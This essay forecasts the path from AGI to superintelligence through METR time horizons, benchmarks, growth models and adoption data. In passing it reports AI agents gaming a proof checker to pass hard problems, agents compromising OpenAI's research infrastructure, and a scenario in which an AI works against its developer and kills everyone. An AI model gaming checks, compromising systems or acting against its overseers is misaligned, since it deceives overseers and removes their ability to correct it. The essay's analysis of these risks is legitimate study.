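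METR calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". Its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. None of the tasks METR had in January involved going back and forth with a human, so its data could not show whether an AI with a three-year horizon would need a manager's feedback along the way, as a person would.

The straight line could also underestimate future progress. An AI that could do everything people can would have an infinite horizon, because no task would be too long for it. Growth would eventually have to become faster than exponential to reach that point. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing only the assumption about how much faster growth becomes can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

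### How firm the measurements are

Long tasks are expensive to write and time, so METR has never had many. *How to game the METR plot* objected that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models. One or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon substantially, and AI companies were training their models on these same kinds of skill. METR's January update, METR (2026), enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By February, METR (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated, with the best models passing almost everything in it. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. The November suite has longer tasks, but the update's full title still includes the claim that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

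When a model passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to half, so the estimated horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. In a March analysis by METR (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. When METR edited the results so that the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to nine hours. The fitted curve has only one slope, so removing failures on easy tasks makes the whole curve steeper, and a steeper curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the same model's horizon to just over seven hours.

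METR had also found a mistake in its statistics that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. It thinks the choice of tasks affects its estimates more than any of this, often by a factor of two in either direction. In January it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and said that this uncertainty should be taken seriously.

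METR responds that the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon. If a suite contains easy tasks, every model's horizon rises and the slope barely changes. I see no good objection to this when errors are the same at every task length, but some errors may grow with length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time. Most of the longer tasks in the early suites also had estimated lengths, so a consistent error in those estimates could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

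The unit may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AIs to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on how long it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some earlier growth less impressive, but not the recent growth, which took place well above 30 minutes.

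### Scales and tests with no mark for superintelligence

Combining many tests is one way around saturation, because new, harder tests can still measure progress once AIs score near the maximum on old ones. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model jointly estimates how capable each AI is and how hard each test is from which AIs do well on which tests, in units set by convention. Epoch reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a week later. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress at that pace.

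The index has risen roughly in a straight line while time horizons have grown exponentially, though both describe much the same models. If a year brings 14 points and a tenfold longer horizon, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about four points. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no scale on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement, as each additional degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Neither curve therefore shows the true shape of progress. A higher score is evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better it is.

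To apply the least demanding definition of superintelligence, you only need to know whether an AI is better than the best humans. You can find this out for a given task by having them compete. Definitions that require the AI to be greatly or overwhelmingly better also require knowing how much better it is, which no score measures.

An "AI IQ" could not identify a superintelligence, because IQ ranks people against other people. The average is 100, and every 15 points is one standard deviation. On that scale, only about one person in eight billion would reach 195, so a much higher score would not correspond to any meaningful rank among people.

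An IQ score such as 140 also brings to mind a clever person. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single number is informative about a person. It is much less informative about GPT-5, because the model's scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' test are very uneven. A model with an unremarkable average can have abilities that no human has, and the average doesn't reflect that a company can run thousands of copies. An alarming IQ score proves little either, since a model with a genius's score might fail at a clerk's job.

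Tests designed to find what AI lacks have not lasted long either. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small game-like environments whose rules the player must work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

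On ARC-AGI-3, a weakness that looked fundamental in the spring had mostly disappeared by the autumn. But people can solve the whole test, so a perfect score shows only that AI has matched them on it. A public test of a weakness also gives developers a target, so ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of how quickly known gaps close than of how many gaps nobody has thought to test.

Researchers had predicted that the time horizon for questions models must answer without first writing out their reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, and the suite of questions used to measure it is also close to saturation.

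### Mathematics that people had not managed

A model can't have memorised the answer to an unsolved problem. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day, according to its report, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

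On this one problem, AI helped to do what generations of experts had not, and DeepMind's definition of superintelligence calls for this kind of comparison. But the definition also requires reliability across virtually all tasks. P versus NP, the best-known open question about what computers can solve efficiently, remained open in early December. Successes also make news more often than failed attempts, so a list of solved problems is poor evidence of the success rate.

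Claude also had human help with the Riemann proof. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). People contributed less to one of the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

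These proofs are strong evidence against the idea that AI trained on human work must level off at human ability. Reinforcement learning rewards any output that passes a check, even if no person has ever produced it. It suits mathematics and programming unusually well because a computer can check the results. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes years to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

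### Whether the weak spots will last

METR's November update included tasks of that second kind. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

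Abilities also vary widely outside research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to areas such as self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. Horizons were similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Growth looked exponential in other areas too.

If the growth is also equally fast, the weaker abilities mostly just reach the same level later. A horizon 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years at the current pace. By the time the weakest ability reached human level, the others would be far above it. An AI that had only just become general would therefore already be superhuman at most things, which is what Genewein and colleagues expect of the first AGI.

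Yudkowsky and Soares argue more from history in *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a page of their online supplement. AI could barely tell cats from cars until 2012, lost to the best Go players until 2016, and struggled to talk coherently in 2019. In July 2025 it was bad at Pokémon. Each time researchers overcome one obstacle they turn to the next, and there are now far more researchers than in 2012. This history is a good reason not to treat a current weakness as permanent. But the examples are obstacles that were overcome, chosen afterwards, and they don't show how long the remaining ones will take, which Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows.

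The strongest evidence against a simple delay comes from work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from Epoch's index with data on how well AI does the jobs that staff at OpenAI and Google give it. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than the horizon in Google's. A fixed gap of 33 times would equal about 18 months of progress at METR's rate. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because performance on real work is improving more slowly than the extrapolations.

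If that continues, the 22-month extrapolation applies to tests, not jobs. But the comparison has weaknesses. Naam used converted scores rather than METR's direct measurements, and staff may hand over some tasks that nobody could finish, though Naam answers this objection in an addendum. The gap also seems smaller at lower reliability, since in October OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.

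Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. METR had inside access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's progress on Epoch's index has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as it was before, and METR estimates the overall speed-up in capabilities at about 1.3 to 3 times.

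Around the start of 2025, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* described a slow and a fast path to AGI. On the slow path, AI keeps improving at self-contained problems with clear answers but not at much else, and by 2035 the world is not drastically different. The fast path also has an "awkward intermediate period" in which AI is superhuman at self-contained mathematics and coding but still limited elsewhere, including at setting research agendas. This fairly describes late 2026, so we can't tell from the proofs and coding scores alone which path we are on. Progress on messy work with no clear answers would be more informative. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, though they started from a low level.

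## Models of what follows human-level AI

No AI system yet matches people at everything, so researchers have to study what happens after that point with theoretical models rather than test scores. In most of these models, each improvement in AI helps produce the next, and the conclusions depend heavily on one or two numbers that researchers can estimate only roughly.

### Thresholds

In a nuclear chain reaction, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons, which split more atoms. If each neutron leads on average to 0.98 neutrons in the next generation, about 13% of the original number (0.98^100) remain after 100 generations, and the reaction is dying out. If each leads to 1.02, there are about seven times as many as at the start and the number keeps climbing, even though the individual collisions are the same in both cases.

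The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that smooth progress, such as the steady growth in METR's time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete), can still have drastic results. Its example is a chain reaction, which grows rapidly once conditions pass a threshold. Feedback loops often cause such thresholds, and AI that builds better AI would be a feedback loop.

Physicists can predict when a nuclear chain reaction will become self-sustaining. If each neutron leads to *k* others on average and *k* is below 1, a neutron from an outside source produces a chain of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in total, which is 10 at *k* = 0.9 and 50 at *k* = 0.98. Enrico Fermi's team tracked this multiplication while stacking the first reactor in 1942, and could predict about which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining because they knew the law and could measure *k*. Yudkowsky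 and Soares think nobody understands intelligence well enough to do the same for AI, so a threshold could be near or far without anyone knowing.

Their evidence that intelligence has thresholds comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts, with no special module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet a huge gap in ability opened up quickly by evolutionary standards.

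This shows that a modest change in a brain can come before an enormous change in what a species can do, but not that size is the trigger. By the supplement's own figures, which include an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, AI models grew about a thousandfold in four years. That is like repeating the increase from chimpanzee to human more than five times, yet no single step opened a comparable gap in ability. Much of the human lead also consists of knowledge built up over thousands of generations, which a person raised alone would lack. AI had that knowledge from the start. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, and suggest that long-term memory might instead. The comparison is a reason to take a sudden jump seriously, but it is a single case and doesn't show when a jump would come.

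AI's effect on research could also seem sudden without feedback. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that humanity's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times as fast. Suppose, in rounder numbers, that AI's contribution to research starts at a thousandth of humanity's and grows at a steady tenfold a year. After two years it adds 10% to the total, which few people outside the field would notice. After three years it has doubled the total, and after four the total is 11 times what humans do alone.

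### The growth model

The standard model of recursive improvement comes from the economics of research. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much AI work a given stock of chips can do, and let *R* be the research effort spent on improving it. With suitable units,

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*b*) *R*^*c*

The exponent *c* describes how much progress speeds up when effort increases. It is probably below 1, because if the number of researchers doubles, they will duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* describes how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

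Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Better software then means more AI researchers, or faster ones, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* ∝ *A*^(*c*−*b*)

As the software improves, the growth rate rises if *c* is larger than *b* and falls if *c* is smaller. Researchers usually write this as a ratio, *r* = *c*/*b*, with the threshold at *r* = 1. The ratio has the same role as the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces in a nuclear chain reaction.

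When *b* = 1, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. Each doubling is therefore 13% shorter than the last if *r* is 1.2 and 23% longer if *r* is 0.7. The table shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took three months.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 52% longer | 30 years |
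| 0.7 | 23% longer | 7.6 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 17 months |
| 3.6 | 84% shorter | under 4 months |

For any *r* above 1, the formula gives infinite improvement in a finite time. At *r* = 1.2, this happens after about 23 months. No real system can improve infinitely, so the formula must stop applying before then. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape well before any singularity, but say nobody knows at what point. An *r* below 1 still allows a lot of progress. At *r* = 0.7, the software improves a thousandfold in under eight years with no new chips.

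### Estimates of r

When progress is steady, *r* is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort, so we can estimate it from history. Computer chips are a useful example because people often cite them as proof that research gets harder. Genewein and colleagues quote an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, or just over four doublings of effort. Over roughly the same four decades, the number of transistors doubled about 20 times, so *r* was about 5, far above 1, even though chip research became much harder.

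The estimates for AI software are closer to the threshold. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought put *r* at about 1.2 when AI takes over the research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 (the first and last rows of the table). They also expect *r* to fall as software approaches its limits. They estimate about a 60% chance that AI software makes more than three years of progress in under a year, but only about a 20% chance that it makes more than ten years of progress in that time.

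*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimates the returns to R&D for several kinds of software. Its estimate for the chess program Stockfish was about 0.8. Estimates for some other areas, including computer vision, were above 1, but with wide margins of error.

A much better estimate is hard to get with this method because nobody has a good count of research effort. Genewein and colleagues say that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling about threefold a year. If research effort doubled each year over the same period, *r* would be 1.6, but if it quadrupled, *r* would be 0.8. So whether the model predicts an explosion can depend on how fast research effort is assumed to have grown.

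### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

AI researchers also need chips to run experiments on. The companies' research staff and their stock of chips grew together, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which produced the progress. If the chips mattered most, a million AI researchers sharing the same chips might achieve little more than a thousand would.

The model can include this by splitting research effort into labour *L* and computing power *C*:

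*R* = *L*^α *C*^(1−α)

With *C* fixed and *L* growing in proportion to *A*, the effective value of *r* becomes α*r*. If labour and computing power matter equally, so that α is one half, an *r* of 1.2 falls to 0.6 and there is no explosion. At that *r*, an explosion would require α to exceed 83%. Even this formula may overstate what extra labour can do, because it assumes that labour can substitute for chips indefinitely, though at a worsening rate. If every idea needs an experiment of a fixed size, extra researchers add nothing once the chips are fully in use.

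In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to test how well labour can replace computing power. Two versions of their analysis gave opposite answers. In the first, labour replaced computing power easily. In the second, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, labour could hardly replace it at all. The two versions differ on whether researchers can learn what they need to know about big models from small experiments, and outsiders have little data on that.

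The main reply to the bottleneck objection is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. More efficient software also lets them run more experiments on the same chips. Genewein and colleagues mention both effects but also point out that digital researchers, however fast they think, have to wait for the results of ever larger experiments.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in the following week, the computing power used for training work on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of what was freed. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. This evidence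 doesn't give a value for α, but it counts against models in which only AI labour matters.

### Four routes from AGI to ASI

The growth model covers one route to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four: scaling up, new paradigms, collectives of AIs, and recursive improvement. These could run in parallel. In the essay *What comes after AGI?* (November 2026), Genewein presents the same four routes and argues that the subject is moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research.

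Scaling is the easiest to quantify. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, investment 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. After ten years at that rate, someone who can run one copy of an AI today could run ten billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

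Investment can't keep growing at that rate for long, since it would increase a hundredfold in five years. But even if investment stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI task to fall at least fourfold a year. Work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a thousand dollars in ten years. They call the result "cognitive industrialization", which requires no AI more capable than today's.

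It is uncertain how much capability more computing power would add. If each further step in capability needs ten times as much computing power as the last, exponential growth in computing power gives only steady progress. If capability grows in proportion to computing power, it grows exponentially too. Scaling also needs data, and high-quality text may run out later this decade. Companies can generate more data with AI, as Google DeepMind did when its AlphaZero program reached superhuman chess by learning from games against itself. Each chess game has a clear result to learn from, though, and training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered writing makes it worse.

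New paradigms would be larger changes in how AI works, such as a different architecture or way of learning. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the basic recipe of the last few years won't reach AGI without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training. They expect some of these additions to be ordinary extensions of current methods. A paradigm shift is nearly impossible to forecast, and they think one is most likely after the current approach reaches its limits. An apparent plateau would therefore be weak evidence that superintelligence is far off.

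The third route doesn't require any individual AI to be smarter than a person. A company of AGIs could outperform any of its members, as human companies do, but with fewer coordination problems. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. Copies of one model could also directly share what they learn. But human groups benefit from having members who know different things, and it's unclear how much near-identical copies would gain from working as a group, beyond doing more work at once.

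One friction is that current systems learn mostly from concepts people have already worked out, which might hold back individual AIs while leaving collectives room to advance. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. If they are right, AI may have to discover new concepts through observation and experiment, at the speed of laboratory work. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't settle this, because people had already stated the problems in existing concepts. Even with this limit, vast numbers of copies of an AI could run at great speed, which might be enough for superintelligence as DeepMind defines it.

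The fourth route is recursive improvement. AI could improve itself by writing better code for its successor, by producing data, proofs and tools that later systems learn from, or by dividing its work among specialists and reinvesting what that saves. Genewein and colleagues think weak loops of this kind are already running. Their strongest reason for expecting more is the supply of labour. At tenfold growth a year, it would take little more than a year to match the 18-fold increase in researchers that Moore's law needed over decades. They consider it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants would make almost no difference.

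The loop also needs a way to tell whether each new system is better than the last, and scores can be misleading. In one experiment that the report describes, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. A self-improving system that selects for scores like these would get better at exploiting the checker. This could stall progress, but it isn't good news for safety, because it could also produce a capable AI with the wrong goals.

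People might also slow AI down on purpose. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's chief scientist has called AI an "alien mind" and hopes for a slowdown. Genewein and colleagues think deliberate limits are plausible but that competition between companies and countries works against them.

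The four routes to superintelligence aren't independent, because scaling, large collectives and most forms of recursive improvement all need much more computing power. A shortage of chips or money would slow all three, and an enforced international halt could stop all four. Having several routes does make the forecast less vulnerable to narrower problems, such as running out of training text or *r* turning out to be 0.7. Genewein and colleagues claim only that continued acceleration can't be ruled out.

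### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, puts far more weight on one route, the automation of AI research. It follows a fictional company that automates this work in stages. By March 2027 the company has an AI that is better than its best programmers, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Algorithmic progress becomes only about four times faster, because experiments and judgement are still bottlenecks. By September a new AI is better than people at research itself and the speed-up reaches about fiftyfold, with superintelligence following within months.

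The research milestones matter in this scenario because each determines how soon the next arrives and what people can still do. In the autumn of 2027, the company finds evidence that its AI is working against it, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it. The scenario has an ending for each decision. In one, the company races on and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and returns to a system it can understand better, and people survive. Both endings include superintelligence, so on this account the path to it matters greatly. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, claim that takeoff speed doesn't affect the outcome, though the two groups share many fears.

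A scenario can't show that its turning points are the real ones, and the writers chose where to put the fork. But it includes claims that people can check early, and the AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more than once. In December 2025 it published a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had, mostly because the project expected less speed-up from partly automated research. In the spring of 2026 its lead forecasters moved their dates about a year and a half earlier.

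The new model also shifts the focus from coding to "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running. An AI with better taste makes more progress with the same chips, which is one way around the computing bottleneck. An explosion then depends on whether taste improves faster than good ideas become scarce. This is the comparison between *c* and *b* again, with taste in place of the number of researchers.

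In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 50% during 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026, a speed-up of about 1.3 to 3 times, is consistent with that, although it covers overall progress in capabilities. But a 50% speed-up would also be unsurprising if the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research later stalled. The stages where *AI 2027* would diverge from slower forecasts are still to come.

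### How far the loop has closed

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company wrote their code by hand until 2023, then copied snippets from chatbots for the next two years. Since 2025, agents have written and edited code themselves, sometimes whole files. Anthropic warns that the risk of losing control of AI may grow if it becomes able to fully build its own successors.

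OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on this. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 working days for every day that a person worked, up from less than one before June. That number measures running time, so an agent stuck on a bug for eight hours counts as a full day. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

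The share of work that agents finish is more informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. The rate varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding needed to run finished models for users, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

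The tasks that people still do limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose that AI does a share *f* of all research work instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. Research as a whole then goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Automating the first half of the work adds less speed than going from 90% to 95%, which raises the speed-up from ten times to twenty. This is also a threshold effect, so a modest speed-up today is compatible with a very large one soon after the last human tasks are automated.

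OpenAI's 46% can't be used directly as *f*, because it covers only tasks of a certain length that staff chose to give to agents. The company's other data suggest that people still do the work that delays everything else. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output, and people set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time.

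AI therefore speeds up AI research, but the growth model's assumption that *R* rises in proportion to *A* doesn't hold yet, because people still supply an input that doesn't double when the software does. The success rate doubled in seven months, which suggests that this could change quickly for short tasks. It is weaker evidence about research taste, which nobody has shown how to score.

### If superintelligence is weaker than expected

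Every model so far concerns how capable AI becomes, which leaves open what it could do with that capability. Genewein and colleagues say that even a superintelligence will not be omnipotent and may be unable to cure ageing, upload human brains or rearrange matter with nanobots. Chemical reactions take time however intelligent the AI is, and no computer can simulate complex weather precisely far ahead. Some search problems grow so quickly that adding computing power barely helps.

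Some of these limits are firmer than others. Until October 2026, most computer scientists would have cited the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a reason certain problems must stay hard, but then AI systems refuted it. The laws of physics are less likely to be overturned, though people often overestimate how restrictive they are. For example, a new drug takes years to test partly because bodies respond slowly and partly because of how people organise trials.

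The endpoint argument depends on whether AI can defeat humanity, and many limits on AI also apply to people. An AI that can't predict next month's weather has no disadvantage against people who can't either. The limits that would help people are those that make intelligence matter less relative to things people already have, such as factories, armies and physical control of the chips. If an AI needs years of experiments to develop a decisive weapon, people have years in which they might notice. This idea is close to Amodei's view that returns to intelligence diminish, and it bears directly on the premise that humanity could not stop a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

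But a weaker superintelligence could still win through numbers. Billions of copies of a system only slightly better than the best people could do most of a country's work and run much of its infrastructure. If *r* fell below 1 soon after AI reached human level, the world could spend a decade or more with systems like that. People would then have much longer to study them and build defences, but they would also depend on them more each year.

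## What earlier technologies suggest

Even if AI improves as fast as the growth models allow, it may take much longer to change the world outside the companies that build it. Electricity and computers took decades to have such wide effects. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) that AI will follow the same pattern. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) treated whether AI is normal in this sense as the fundamental question about it.

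Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet, and think it could eventually automate most cognitive tasks. Their central claim, which they restate in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, is that AI does good or harm when people use it, not when developers build it. Getting from development to use takes many slow steps, and people can influence what happens at each one.

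### From invention to use

Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Turning a capable model into a reliable product |
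| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganising companies, changing laws and norms |

Diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, covers early adoption and adaptation. METR's time horizons measure only methods, so they can grow tenfold in a year while most offices change little. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore told readers not to move towards their view because of disappointment with GPT-5, or away from it because of a new breakthrough. This is consistent, but test scores, which are most of the evidence about AI progress, can then hardly count against their view. MIRI's position has a similar problem, because it treats nearly everything before the end as hard to predict.

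Their main historical example is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David described in 1990. According to Buteau's summary in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building, and gained almost nothing. The large gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, factories could be light, single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

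This took about forty years, although engineers could see the potential by 1900. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to David's paper, explains that it made no sense for owners to scrap steam-powered plants that still worked. The best electric factories appeared first in industries where demand was booming, such as tobacco. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of individual North Carolina factories between 1905 and 1926, found that electricity brought large benefits but that many manufacturers didn't adopt it, partly because of problems with finance and infrastructure.

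Some of these obstacles don't apply to AI, since using a chatbot doesn't require a new building and the data networks already exist. Computing also brought benefits faster than steam had, which Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, takes as a sign that societies have become better at using new technologies. But companies still need to reorganise work. One that gives each employee an AI assistant and changes nothing else may be making the same mistake as the factory owner with one big motor. The history is a good reason to expect a delay, but forty years is a poor estimate of its length.

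### How fast AI is spreading

In August 2024, about two years after the first mass-market generative AI product, 40% of American adults were using generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But most people used AI so little that it took up 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it may have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by hours of use. Their AI as Normal Technology guide adds that almost a year after ChatGPT got its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using one on any given day. They say it is a mistake to confuse deployment with diffusion, because a company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight, but those people still have to find a use for it.

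In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this happened without any hospital or law firm formally adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey, in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. Surveys like these can differ so much because a doctor who once asked a chatbot about a drug and a doctor who consults one about every patient may both count as users.

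Hours of use are also an imperfect measure. The AI Futures Project notes that Amazon has transformed shopping even though the average person spends only a few minutes a week on it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that a survey of adults leaves out companies' own use of AI, including AI built into their software, and probably misses the heaviest individual users. It also argues that search engines and smartphones, which took off within years, are better comparisons than PCs.

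Software companies have changed the most. At some of them, programmers now write very little code by hand. Anthropic says that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. That is fast adoption, but lines of code measure activity, so progress may not have increased eightfold.

The wider economy looks much more like what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. These gains come from spending on AI and from higher share prices, so they would appear even if nobody had found a good use for the models. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

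Furman's figures fit the normal-technology view, but they are only weak evidence for it, because its opponents expected much the same. *AI 2027* also expects diffusion to be gradual until AI can do virtually everything people can. Economic statistics measure the last of the four stages, and they would look similar whether AI research was about to speed up or stall. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from February 2026, describes a scenario in which automated research makes AI improve dramatically faster while most of the public and most policymakers don't notice. Furman's figures do count against the idea that AI has already transformed the economy.

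### Adopters that don't have to wait

Average adoption may be the wrong measure of danger. The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies are lightly regulated, very good at using AI, and able to use their latest models immediately. Recursive improvement could therefore go a long way inside one company while hospitals were still preparing their staff to use AI.

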